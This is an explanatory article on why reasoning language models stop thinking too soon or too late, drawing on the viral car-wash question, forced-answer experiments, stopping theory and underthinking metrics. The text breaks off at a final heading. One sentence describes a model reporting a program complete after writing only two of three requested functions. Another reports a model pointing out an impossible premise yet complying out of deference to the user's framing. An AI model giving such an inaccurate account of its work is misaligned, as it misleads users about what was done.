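# Premature Commitment in AI Reasoning: When and Why Models Stop Thinking Too Soon

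## What it means for a model to stop reasoning too soon

Premature commitment is the tendency of an AI model to settle on an answer, or to end its reasoning, when further thought would have improved the result enough to justify the extra computation. It mainly affects reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. After each step, the model either continues reasoning or stops. Stopping too soon means missing answers it could have found, while continuing too long wastes computation and can lead it to abandon a correct answer.

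A question that spread on social media in February 2026 has become the stock example of a model stopping too soon. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away (50 in the original post). The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the question mentions the short distance and leaves that requirement unstated. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Wunderlich (2026) reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 of the 53 chose driving on a single try and only 5 did so every time in ten tries. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive.

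### The car-wash study

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (July 2026) examined how regularly the failure occurs in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose internals anyone can inspect. Jo asked the question under five sets of background instructions: none; an expert-adviser role; the role plus an instruction to answer under the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result (STAR); the role plus a user profile stating that the car was in the driveway; and everything together. Jo ran each set 21 times with the model's thinking mode on and 21 times with it off, for 210 runs in all. Qwen3-8B also graded the answers, after Jo checked that its grades matched human grades in 62 of 64 test cases.

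The model recommended walking in 194 runs and driving in 10, and did not commit to either in 6. The share of wrong answers among the sampled runs was at least 85% under every set of instructions. Even with the profile, which revealed the car's location, 85% of answers were wrong with thinking on and 100% with thinking off.

Jo describes a thinking-mode transcript in which the model treated the question as a matter of preference and considered walking speed, weather and effort. It wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe...", then moved on without working out where the car was. Under the Action heading, it recommended walking. Most of the individual steps are sensible, but they don't bear on the fact that decides the answer.

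Thinking mode helped only slightly. It produced nine of the ten correct answers, an improvement that Jo puts at about five percentage points. The benefit looked larger in the first round of runs, when Jo had capped the output at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Thinking then seemed to bring the rate of wrong answers as low as 45% under some instructions. But 35 of the thinking runs contained no recommendation, and when Jo read them, she found that the cap had cut off 31 before the model finished thinking. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, this larger benefit disappeared.

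The STAR headings gave the worst result, 100% wrong with thinking on or off. By contrast, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that the same headings raised the number of correct answers from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0 to 17 out of 20. In all 17 successes, the model wrote under the Task heading that the car had to be moved; in the 3 failures, it wrote about moving the person. Perhaps the headings help a model that states the goal correctly, and only make one that doesn't reach the Action line sooner. The benefit is also fragile. A 2026 follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the STAR prompt alone, but only 0 to 30% of the time when that prompt was inside a longer one.

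Jo also checked whether the answer could be read from Qwen3-8B's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, before it appeared in the text. This was done with an "activation oracle", a second language model trained to answer plain questions about activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs (68%). It answered "walk" only 17% of the time when given activations from unrelated texts, so a general bias towards the word cannot explain the result. The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six runs in this set that ended in the right answer, which is consistent with walking being the default and long deliberation occasionally overturning it.

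Jo rightly calls this internal evidence preliminary. It comes from only 22 runs, which were selected by a fixed rule rather than at random, and the rule excluded four of the ten correct runs. Jo also probed only one of the network's 36 layers. "Walk" readings rose from 6 of 16 walking runs at the start to 10 of 16 just before the answer, but the rise was not significant (p = 0.34), so the data cannot show whether the commitment strengthened during the reasoning or was there all along. The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. When the activations included the recommendation, the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 cases if Jo asked "walk or drive?", but in only 2 of 16 if Jo asked openly what answer the model would give. The behavioural result is much more robust, though it too concerns one model and one question.

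If extra thinking hardly helps, the model may not have stopped too soon at all. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of two open models as they finished reading 100 everyday scenarios of the same type. The classifiers were 94.5% and 88% accurate at telling whether the hidden premise applied, so the activations contained that information, whether or not the models used it to answer. Raising the thinking budget of four other models from 256 to 16,384 tokens barely changed the pattern of their errors. Such cases seem to lack reasoning that could still change the answer, so a careful definition of premature commitment has to refer to further *open* reasoning, not simply to more tokens.

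The original question is now nearly useless as a test. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that models have since learned it from the web. Similar questions still work. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the July 2026 versions of ten models. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to one's car, the average model chose driving 46% of the time. They also paired each scenario with one in which the premise no longer holds, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, and the models still picked the cautious option in 12 to 39% of those trials. A correct "drive" is therefore weak evidence that the model thought about the car.

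### Tokens, chains of thought and forced answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, then a program picks one and appends it to the text. The computation behind each token is roughly fixed, so a model has to write more tokens before its answer to do more computation on a hard question. A chain of thought provides those extra tokens. Later tokens can also draw on what the chain of thought already contains, so its mistakes can carry forward along with its useful steps.

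Earlier models wrote out chains of reasoning mostly when a prompt asked for them. Developers train reasoning models to do so unprompted, usually by reinforcement learning on final answers. The model attempts a problem with a checkable solution many times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the network to make the successful attempts more likely. Suppose three of eight attempts are right, and those three rechecked a step. The model then becomes slightly more likely to recheck steps on the next problem. Over many problems, it develops habits of checking, backtracking and trying alternatives, which make the chains longer. In its simplest form, this procedure has no separate reward for stopping at the right moment. It rewards every token of a successful attempt equally, including pointless detours, and does not penalize length.

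A model ends its chain of reasoning by generating a special marker, a token with a probability like any other. Researchers can also end the chain themselves by cutting it at some point, inserting the marker and the first words of an answer, and letting the model complete the sentence. This produces a forced answer, which is what the model would have replied had it stopped there. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of the chain, which gave a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ for each question. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at least once in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

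A model shows early commitment when its forced answer reaches its final value well before the chain ends. This may be harmless. If the answer was right at A₀ and stayed right, the reasoning that followed only used extra tokens. Later sections explain how to locate the point of commitment.

### Four behaviours that pass for one

The literature uses "underthinking" and "premature commitment" for several behaviours that need different remedies.

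A model may skip reasoning, answering with little or no chain of thought when the question needs one. This case is the easiest to test, because one can turn thinking on and compare the answers. On the hard problems in *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B scored 14.0% without thinking and 47.7% with it. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks tried the car-wash question on consumer chat products in May 2026, with one run per setting. Every GPT model recommended walking with thinking off, and all but one answered correctly with thinking on. Chris Hay, also of IBM, attributes the viral failures in general to small models or to models with thinking turned off. Having thinking off fits the GPT runs, but it doesn't explain the failure of Qwen3-8B, which thought at length and still recommended walking.

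A model may instead raise the right idea and abandon it before working it out. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, then chose walking. More tokens would not obviously have helped, since the model had already written the useful idea and needed to follow it up. But a right idea in the transcript does not prove that the model failed because it abandoned the idea. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 requests around impossible premises, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and selected them for their ability to trip models up. On 44% of them, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and carried out the request anyway. That looks more like deference to the user's framing than like abandoning an idea too soon.

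In Jo's transcripts, the model settles on an answer early and spends most of its reasoning defending it, although nothing in that reasoning established it. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measures something similar in questions about pictures. It scored each answer option at the start, at each quarter and at the end of the reasoning chain. In 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and never lost it, which the paper calls premature commitment. *TopoBench* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, uses the same term for a provably wrong step that the model builds on for at least three more steps, even if it later backtracks. Both papers count errors that persist, but neither shows that keeping the answer open for longer would have corrected them with an acceptable amount of extra computation. If the model can't solve a question anyway, settling early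 does no harm.

Finally, a model may stop before finishing the task. It may submit a proof with one case missing, or report that a program is complete after writing two of the three functions the user asked for. This can happen even if the model hasn't reached a wrong conclusion or abandoned an idea. Output cut off by an external token cap, as in Jo's first round, looks similar but isn't evidence of how the model itself judges when to stop.

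One transcript can show more than one of these. For example, Qwen3-8B dropped the question of where the car was and also kept arguing for walking.

### Two kinds of overthinking

Verbose overthinking means continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer, without changing that answer. *OptimalThinkingBench* includes a set of easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. On this set, Qwen3-8B scored 98.1% using an average of 1,588 thinking tokens, compared with 95.9% without thinking. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the unnecessary reasoning to models failing to recognise that their answer is correct or being unable to confirm it reliably.

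Harmful overthinking happens when a model reaches a correct answer, keeps reasoning, and abandons it. In April 2026, chorrocks recorded a run in which DeepSeek R1 reached "drive", then treated the question as a riddle and finished with "walk". In a May run, the updated model kept the correct answer. These are single runs, but they show that a final answer can be misleading. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B both ended with "walk", but DeepSeek R1 would have done better to stop sooner, while Qwen3-8B needed to re-examine its premise.

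### Why length does not tell them apart

On about half of the multiple-choice questions that Datta and colleagues used, the forced answer never changed from A₀ to the end, even though the chains could run to hundreds of tokens. Short replies are just as ambiguous. In chorrocks's records, Claude Opus 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in fourteen visible tokens, and GPT 5.4 answered it wrongly in eighteen.

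Averages over many questions also mislead. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that wrong answers on reasoning benchmarks generally come with longer chains, and attributes this to harder problems needing more exploration. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) explains how this pattern can create the illusion that length itself does damage. Suppose a model answers 80 easy questions correctly within 1,000 tokens each, and spends 10,000 tokens on each of 20 hard ones, getting half of them right. Accuracy is 100% for the short chains and 50% for the long ones, but cutting the long ones short might have lost all ten of their correct answers.

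Comparing attempts at the same question is fairer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does this and finds that length matters mainly on questions the model solves some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaks when a reasoning chain is about as long as the average correct attempt or slightly shorter, and drops when the chain is much shorter or longer than that. Accuracy stays high on easy questions at nearly any length, and stays low on the hardest ones. So a number of tokens that is too few for one question can be more than enough for another.

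The length of a reasoning chain carries some information about how hard a problem is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares how many tokens models use with how long people take on puzzles about finding the best explanation for some facts. It finds a clear correlation for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B, after controlling for question length. But *Performative Thinking?* (2025) finds that in maze problems, chain length tracks difficulty only when the mazes resemble those in the training data. A long chain may therefore mean that a problem is hard or that it is unfamiliar. In either case, length doesn't show whether the model stopped at the right point, because that depends on what it would have answered had it stopped earlier or continued.

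## Theory: when stopping is worth more than continuing

Suppose a model is 2,000 tokens into a problem. The stop-now accuracy is the probability that it would be right if forced to answer immediately. The continue accuracy is the probability that its final answer would be right if it reasoned to its natural end. Ignoring the extra tokens that continuing would use, the model should choose the option with the higher accuracy. Both accuracies have to be measured from the same point in the same chain of reasoning, or differences in difficulty between problems will distort the comparison.

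*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Jianghong Zhou, Hao Rong and Chen Lin, November 2026) analyzes this comparison mathematically. It calls the accuracy from stopping at step t the "commitment" (πₜ) and the accuracy from continuing the "verdict" (Φₜ). Commitment here means how likely the current answer is to be right, not how firmly the model has settled on it.

### Why a forecast of the final answer is not enough

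Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether a chain will end in a correct answer. Such a probe estimates Φ. Even if its forecast were exact, it would not fall as the model starts to abandon a good answer, so it could not serve as an alarm for this.

Let Y be 1 if the final answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The forecast at step t is the average of Y over everything the model might write from there on:

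Φₜ = E[Y | text up to t]

After one more paragraph there is more text to go on, and the forecast becomes Φₜ₊₁ = E[Y | text up to t+1]. Now take the average of this new forecast over all the paragraphs the model might write next. Averaging over the next paragraph, and within each case over everything that could follow it, is the same as averaging over every continuation from step t. So

E[Φₜ₊₁ | text up to t] = E[Y | text up to t] = Φₜ

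For example, suppose the forecast is 50%. There is a 3/4 chance that the next paragraph goes well and the forecast rises to 60%, and a 1/4 chance that it goes badly and the forecast drops to 20%. The average is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If the average were 55%, the forecast should already have been 55%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value.

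This derivation holds whether further reasoning helps or hurts. If a model is likely to abandon a correct answer, an exact forecast already includes the expected loss.

The paper illustrates the consequence with two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending right. The current answer is right 75% of the time in one chain and 25% in the other, so stopping gains 25 percentage points in the first and loses 25 in the second. Tracking the forecast over time doesn't distinguish the chains either. In the paper's construction, both forecasts start at 50% and are still 50% a step later, and the outcome is revealed only at the end. The stop-now accuracy starts at 50% in both chains, then moves to 75% in one and 25% in the other.

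Stop-now accuracy, unlike the forecast, can have a predictable trend, which the paper calls drift. The forced answer and the final answer are the same at the end of a chain, so the expected changes in π from now until the end must add up to Φₜ − πₜ. Continuing the first chain lowers expected accuracy by 25 points, and continuing the second raises it by 25. These are net figures, so out of 100 chains like the first, the model might lose 25 right answers and correct no wrong ones, or lose 40 and correct 15.

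The theorem covers only exact forecasts. A real probe measures part of the model's state and makes mistakes, so its readings may well drift predictably. Even a perfect probe of this kind would give only the continue accuracy, which must be compared with the stop-now accuracy. The stop-now accuracy isn't enough by itself either, since a value of 5% is no reason to continue if the continue accuracy is also 5%.

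### Cost and stakes

Thinking uses computation and makes someone wait. Let C be the expected cost of the remaining reasoning, and let the stakes be the amount by which a wrong answer is worse than a right one. Then the model should continue when

stakes × (Φₜ − πₜ) > C

Suppose further reasoning would raise accuracy from 90% to 93% and cost 5 cents in computation. If an error costs $100, the improvement is worth $3 and the model should continue. If an error costs 10 cents, the improvement is worth 0.3 cents and the model should stop. The model breaks even when an error costs about $1.67.

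The chain of thought and both accuracies are identical in the two cases, so the model can't distinguish them using any signal of how settled the answer is. It has to infer the stakes from the request or get them from the user or developer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* states the rule in units of accuracy, with a penalty λ for each unit of computation. Here λ is the cost of a token divided by the stakes, so a developer who sets a single λ for every request treats a drug dose and a pub-quiz question as equally important.

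Higher stakes favour more thought only when continuing improves accuracy. If continue accuracy is below stop-now accuracy, the left-hand side is negative, and raising the stakes makes it more negative. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. If some are much worse than others, one has to compare the two answers' expected values rather than their chances of being right.

Φ assumes that the model, if it continues, will run to its natural end. Suppose forced answers would be right 60% of the time now, 80% after another 1,000 tokens, and 55% at the end. Comparing now with the end favours stopping, but the best plan is to think for 1,000 more tokens and then stop. Optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics that deals with when to act as information arrives, solves such problems by working backwards from the last permitted step. The value at that step is the value of the answer in hand.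 At each earlier step, the value is either that of the answer in hand or the expected value of the next step minus a penalty for the extra thinking, whichever is larger. The rule is to stop the first time the answer in hand is worth at least as much as continuing.

So Φ can understate the value of continuing when the chain can still be stopped later. It is still the right measure for judging an early-exit rule, because the average of π − Φ at the points where the rule stops equals the accuracy the rule gains over letting every chain finish.

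### The value of a computation

AI researchers had a more general version of this rule decades before reasoning models existed. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good, who had chess in mind, independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the resulting decision. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applied the idea to the board game Othello, treating each step of the program's search as a decision, like a move in the game.

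Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001) describes a rule for deciding when to stop computing and act. At any moment an agent has a default action, which it would take if it had to act at once, and some computations it could perform first. The net value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual action, minus the loss from delay. The agent performs the computation with the highest net value, then reassesses, and acts once no computation has a positive net value. Their example is a chief executive who is about to close some factories and could first run a simulation that takes a week. The simulation is worth running if the chance of finding a better plan outweighs the harm of waiting a week. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to chains of thought, where the default action is the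 answer the model would give if it stopped.

A computation has value only if it might change the choice. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, dating from 1990) gives the formula for game moves. To illustrate, suppose a program rates its best move at 5 points and a second move at 4, and searching further into the second move has a 20% chance of raising its rating to 8 and otherwise leaves it below 5. The expected benefit is 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 0.6 points. If further search could not raise the second move above 5, the benefit is zero, however much the program would learn about the position. Russell's Othello program skipped searches that could not change its choice. It won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves deep, and it examined about one-sixtieth as many positions (76,371 against 4,640,323). Eight games are too few to show that it was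 the stronger player.

Continue accuracy is an average over what the model would *in fact* write next, so comparing π and Φ doesn't show whether a different continuation would have helped. In Jo's car-wash runs, Qwen3-8B nearly always went on to recommend walking, so its continue accuracy was very low and stopping it early would have barely reduced accuracy. Working out where the car had to be would have helped a great deal, but the model kept using its tokens on other computations. A gap of zero between π and Φ may therefore mean that a problem is beyond the model, or that the model habitually thinks about the wrong things. To tell which, researchers have to change how the model continues, for instance by having it re-examine its premises, and see whether accuracy rises.

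### Looking only one step ahead

The full value of a computation depends on everything the agent might do after it, which is usually too much to calculate. Russell and Wefald therefore wrote programs that judged each computation as if it were the last before acting. They showed that this assumption is "untenable in general", although their program beat a standard search with it. Hay and colleagues point out that the assumption tends to make an agent stop too early, since it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's choice of action.

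One of their examples shows how, with prices added here for illustration. A player can choose option A, which wins 100 dollars half the time, or option B, which is equally likely to be a version that wins 100 dollars one third of the time or one that wins it two thirds of the time. Before choosing, the player can simulate B for 50 cents a try. If the first simulation wins, the probability that B is the better version rises to 2/3. B's chance of winning is then 5/9, and its expected value is 55.56 dollars, compared with 50 dollars for A.

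The player should pay 50 cents for a second simulation, even though it is worth nothing by the one-step rule. Another win would strengthen the case for B, and a loss would bring B level with A, so neither result would make A the better choice. After a loss, however, the player could simulate once more, and a second loss would put A ahead by 5.56 dollars. Two losses in a row have a probability of 2/9, so this plan is worth 1.23 dollars, which is more than its average cost of 72 cents.

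Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours continuing, so does the optimal rule, which means the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. This suggests one way premature commitment could arise in a reasoning model. A single paragraph of checking seldom overturns an answer, so if each is judged alone, none may seem worth writing. The theorem doesn't show whether language models have learned anything like the one-step rule.

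The same paper shows that, on average, the optimal rule performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If the current answer is 90% likely to be right and an error costs 100 dollars, certainty would be worth 10 dollars, so at 5 cents a step the average cannot exceed 200 steps. A single case can exceed this limit. In the game above, even the optimal rule continues for a long time if wins and losses keep cancelling out, so one very long chain is weak evidence of a bad stopping rule.

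All these results assume an agent that draws the right conclusion from each computation. Such an agent can always keep its earlier choice, so it never expects to choose worse after more thought, and its only reason to stop is the time or compute that thinking takes. But a language model's own text can lead it to a worse answer, and its continue accuracy can fall below its stop-now accuracy. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found this in a small share of cases, which a later section describes.

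### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding whether to think further takes thinking of its own. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement, who must choose a sum, a method for choosing the sum, a way of choosing that method, and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) treats this infinite regress as a reason to look for a different theory of limited agents. Even without an infinite regress, there is a practical difficulty. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), choosing computations optimally is a harder computational problem than the reasoning it is supposed to control, although doing some of it can still be better than doing none.

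Several economists and philosophers have tried to end the regress. Lipman extends the hierarchy of problems until it converges on a limit that contains every option at every level, and looks for the best option there. Mongin looks for cases in which all the levels above a certain point lead to the same action. Thorstad objects that people with limited minds don't face such hierarchies, since each level takes more effort to think about than the last and soon adds very little. Elster proposes simply stopping at some level and taking an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that this assumes without argument that one may stop there, and that deciding what counts as good enough can take thought as well.

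Thorstad would judge three levels separately: how to act, how to deliberate, and how to choose a way of deliberating. Each has its own best answer, and at the higher levels that answer may be to do no thinking at all. So a person can sensibly decide not to give a question much time and then reason badly about it.

Engineers have mostly kept heavy computation out of the moment of decision. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the available time between solving a problem and planning how to solve it, and treat the time needed to work out the division as constant. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), go further and look for the program that does best over the situations a given machine will meet, out of all the programs it can run, rather than the best deliberation in each case. The designer then finds a good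 stopping policy once, in advance. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent learns such a policy from experience.

Reasoning models fit this last approach best. The marker that ends a chain is a token like any other, so the decision to stop needs no extra deliberation, and the regress causes no problem when the model runs. Whether the model stops well depends on whether training has produced a good policy.

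Alex Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) was an early attempt to train a stopping rule. Graves let a network learn how many internal steps to take on each input before producing an output, and added a penalty for time to the training loss. The weight on that penalty corresponds to λ. Graves had to choose it by hand, and reported that the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to the choice.

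A policy also has to be judged by its results over many cases. Thorstad illustrates this with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Avoiding every such mistake would require distrusting every quick answer, which wastes effort whenever the quick answer is right. A good policy therefore accepts some hasty mistakes and some needless checking. A sensible policy could produce a single wrong answer to the car-wash question, but failing it nearly every time, as Qwen3-8B did, is much harder to justify.

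### What the theory leaves to measurement

A model in use cannot measure how accurate it would be if it stopped now or if it continued, because it has one current answer, which is right or wrong, and will write only one continuation. Researchers with an answer key can estimate both accuracies. They make the model answer at a chosen point and grade that answer, then let it finish from the same point several times, with fresh random choices, and count how many of the final answers are right.

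If the true continue accuracy at some point is 93%, a hundred continuations will estimate it only to within about five points, which is too coarse to distinguish it from 90%. With an error cost of 100 dollars, that difference determined whether to stop or continue. Researchers therefore average over many points and problems. The averages can show that a model tends to stop too soon, but seldom that it did so in a particular chain.

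A deployed model can't use this method because it has no answer key, and because a hundred continuations take far more compute than the single one whose value is in doubt. It has to rely on signals that take less compute, such as its own confidence or whether successive forced answers agree. Both accuracies also depend on the set-up. Forcing the answer differently can change the stop-now accuracy, and further training changes how a model continues, so a stopping rule that suits one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

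## Evidence from transcripts: promising lines of reasoning that are dropped

Estimating continue accuracy requires generating many fresh continuations from the same point. It takes less compute to search what the model has already written for good ideas that it left unfinished. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, later presented at NeurIPS, and named the behaviour "underthinking". They use the word only for abandoning promising lines too early. In some later benchmarks, it means any failure to think enough.

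### More switching in wrong answers

Wang and colleagues mainly studied two models with visible chains of thought, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They used three test sets: the hardest level of MATH500, a set of high-school competition problems; GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions; and AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a harder mathematics competition.

They divided each response into "thoughts", meaning stretches of reasoning between changes of approach. They read QwQ's responses and collected phrases that signal a change, such as "alternatively". Then they had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, find every such phrase in a response and decide whether it marked a real change or was only a stylistic habit.

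On AIME 2024, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between thoughts. For two conventional models, which don't write long chains of thought, right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

Frequent switching can be reasonable, since someone who has no idea how to solve a problem should try one approach after another. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to find out whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the correct answer. They used two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output as judges. Each judge received the problem, one thought and the correct answer. It had to check the thought, continue it to the correct answer if possible, and rate out of 2 how confident it was that the thought could lead there. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

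By this test, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often among the first few.

### The underthinking score

To measure the behaviour, Wang and colleagues defined a score that covers only the wrong responses:

score = average of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens in the response)

A response with no correct thought contributes zero, on the grounds that the model did not understand the problem and so had nothing promising to abandon.

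In one example, QwQ wrote 7,681 tokens divided into 25 thoughts. In the first thought, which took 411 tokens, it recognised that the two given equations resembled those of ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11), which was a sound start. It then used another 7,270 tokens on other approaches and finished with a guess. The response's score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946, so nearly 95% of the tokens came after an idea that the judges considered sufficient.

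A more accurate model can get a worse score. The table gives the results for the two main models, with scores multiplied by 100. The last column multiplies the score by the share of answers that were wrong, which is the same as counting every right answer as zero.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy (%) | Score, wrong answers only | Score, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, hardest level | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
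| MATH500, hardest level | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5 | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6 | 48.3 | 19.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7 | 65.0 | 34.6 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 37.0 | 9.9 |

On the first two test sets, DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate but has a worse (higher) score when only wrong answers are counted. Counting all answers reverses the ranking. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 does better by either measure, but its score there is based on only eight wrong answers.

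The score can also favor worse reasoning. A model that never finds the right approach scores zero, the best possible result, while a model that finds it but still fails scores worse the earlier that approach appears.

A more serious problem is that the score leaves out right answers, so it can't be used to check whether models drop good ideas more often when they fail. Models may also drop good ideas and still answer correctly, by returning to them later or finding another route. If this happens about as often in right answers as in wrong ones, dropping good ideas wastes tokens but doesn't explain the failures.

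### Whether the dropped ideas were any good

Wang and colleagues checked their judges on 90 of QwQ's responses to AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. They used the last thought in each response, because the final answer shows whether that thought was right. The judges accepted 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and rejected 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones.

That is fairly accurate for a single thought, but the errors add up over a long response. The judges accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts. If a response contains six thoughts, all wrong, and the judges' errors are independent, the chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.818⁶, or about 70%. With 25 thoughts, it is over 99%. The true figures are probably lower because the errors are probably not independent. A judge that gets a problem wrong may misjudge every thought about it. Even so, judging errors could account for much of the finding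 that over 70% of wrong responses contain a correct thought.

The check also used last thoughts, when it should have used early ones. A last thought usually reaches an answer, which the judges can compare with the correct answer they were given. An early thought may only set up the problem, and a judge that has the answer may too readily conclude that the set-up leads to it. A judge's ability to finish the work also doesn't show that QwQ could have finished it. The relevant comparison is between how often QwQ would have been right if it had stayed with the idea and how often it was right after switching.

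*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program instead of a judge to determine whether an idea was viable. It chose tasks that allow this: logic-grid puzzles, the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24) and planning problems such as stacking blocks. A language model labelled each step that Qwen3-8B wrote, and a program arranged the intermediate results in a tree. Whenever Qwen3-8B left a branch, the program checked whether a correct solution was still reachable from it.

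Abandoning a viable branch was only weakly associated with wrong answers. Among responses of the same length on the same task, the odds of a wrong answer were 1.07 times as high when the model had abandoned such a branch and 1.24 times as high when it had dropped an achievable subgoal. The main drawback was the extra tokens used. The model typically used 21% of the response's tokens elsewhere after leaving a viable branch, and 47% after dropping a subgoal. It returned to the abandoned branch in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, and when it did not return, it often reached the answer by another path.

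Abandoning a finished solution was the more damaging mistake. Between a sixth and a third of failing responses contained a complete correct solution at some point, but the model then went back to searching or checking. Most of these responses ended with a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. This is harmful overthinking, and the remedy is to stop once the solution is complete.

These results also call for some caution. When four language-model researchers reviewed a sample of the abandonments that the program had flagged, they confirmed only 14 of the 44 they could judge, partly because the text seldom shows whether a branch is still viable. They confirmed 33 of 43 cases in which the model left a finished solution. "Viable" is also a weaker condition than "promising", since a solution may be reachable from a branch even if the model has no idea how to reach it. Comparing responses of equal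 length may hide some of the harm, because abandoning a good idea makes a response longer, and longer responses fail more often. The study covers only Qwen3 models on puzzles and planning. Dropped ideas may matter more in other tasks, such as mathematical proofs, where there may be only one workable approach.

### Difficulty and distraction

Hard problems cause both switching and failure. In Wang and colleagues' data, the number of thoughts rises with the difficulty level of MATH500 problems, so their comparison of right and wrong answers partly compares easy problems with hard ones. The same selection effect distorts curves of accuracy against length.

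Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared different responses to the same question. They collected 16 responses per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and the GPQA Diamond questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then drew each response as a graph, and they had it mark the steps that belonged to abandoned lines of reasoning. For every model, on both test sets, responses with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to be correct.

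The difficulty of the question can't explain this result, but the cause is still unclear. Abandoned branches may lead to failure, or an initial misunderstanding may lead to both. To test this, Feng and colleagues edited 240 responses that had ended in wrong answers. They cut each one off just after a failed branch and had the model generate eight continuations. They then deleted the branch and repeated the process, which raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. When they deleted the last failed branch in DeepSeek-R1's responses, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 23.8%.

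Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt keeps misleading the model after it has moved on, because the text of the attempt remains in the context and influences later reasoning. This explanation differs from Wang and colleagues' and suggests a different remedy. If leftover text from failed attempts causes the errors, the model needs to remove it, and forcing the model to spend longer on each idea could lead to more errors.

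The editing experiment probably overstates the effect, though, because it used only failed responses. As the previous section showed, continue accuracy stays level on average across a random sample of responses. Among responses that failed, it must fall on average, so going back to an earlier point will raise accuracy even if the deleted text did no harm. Repeating the experiment on a random mixture of right and wrong responses would show how much of the improvement remains.

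In another version of the experiment, Feng and colleagues replaced the failed branch with a short summary. This kept most of the improvement in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which used the first failed branch in GPT-oss-120B's responses, the summary raised accuracy only from 28.1% to 29.5%, while deleting the branch raised it to 36.4%.

### Discouraging every switch

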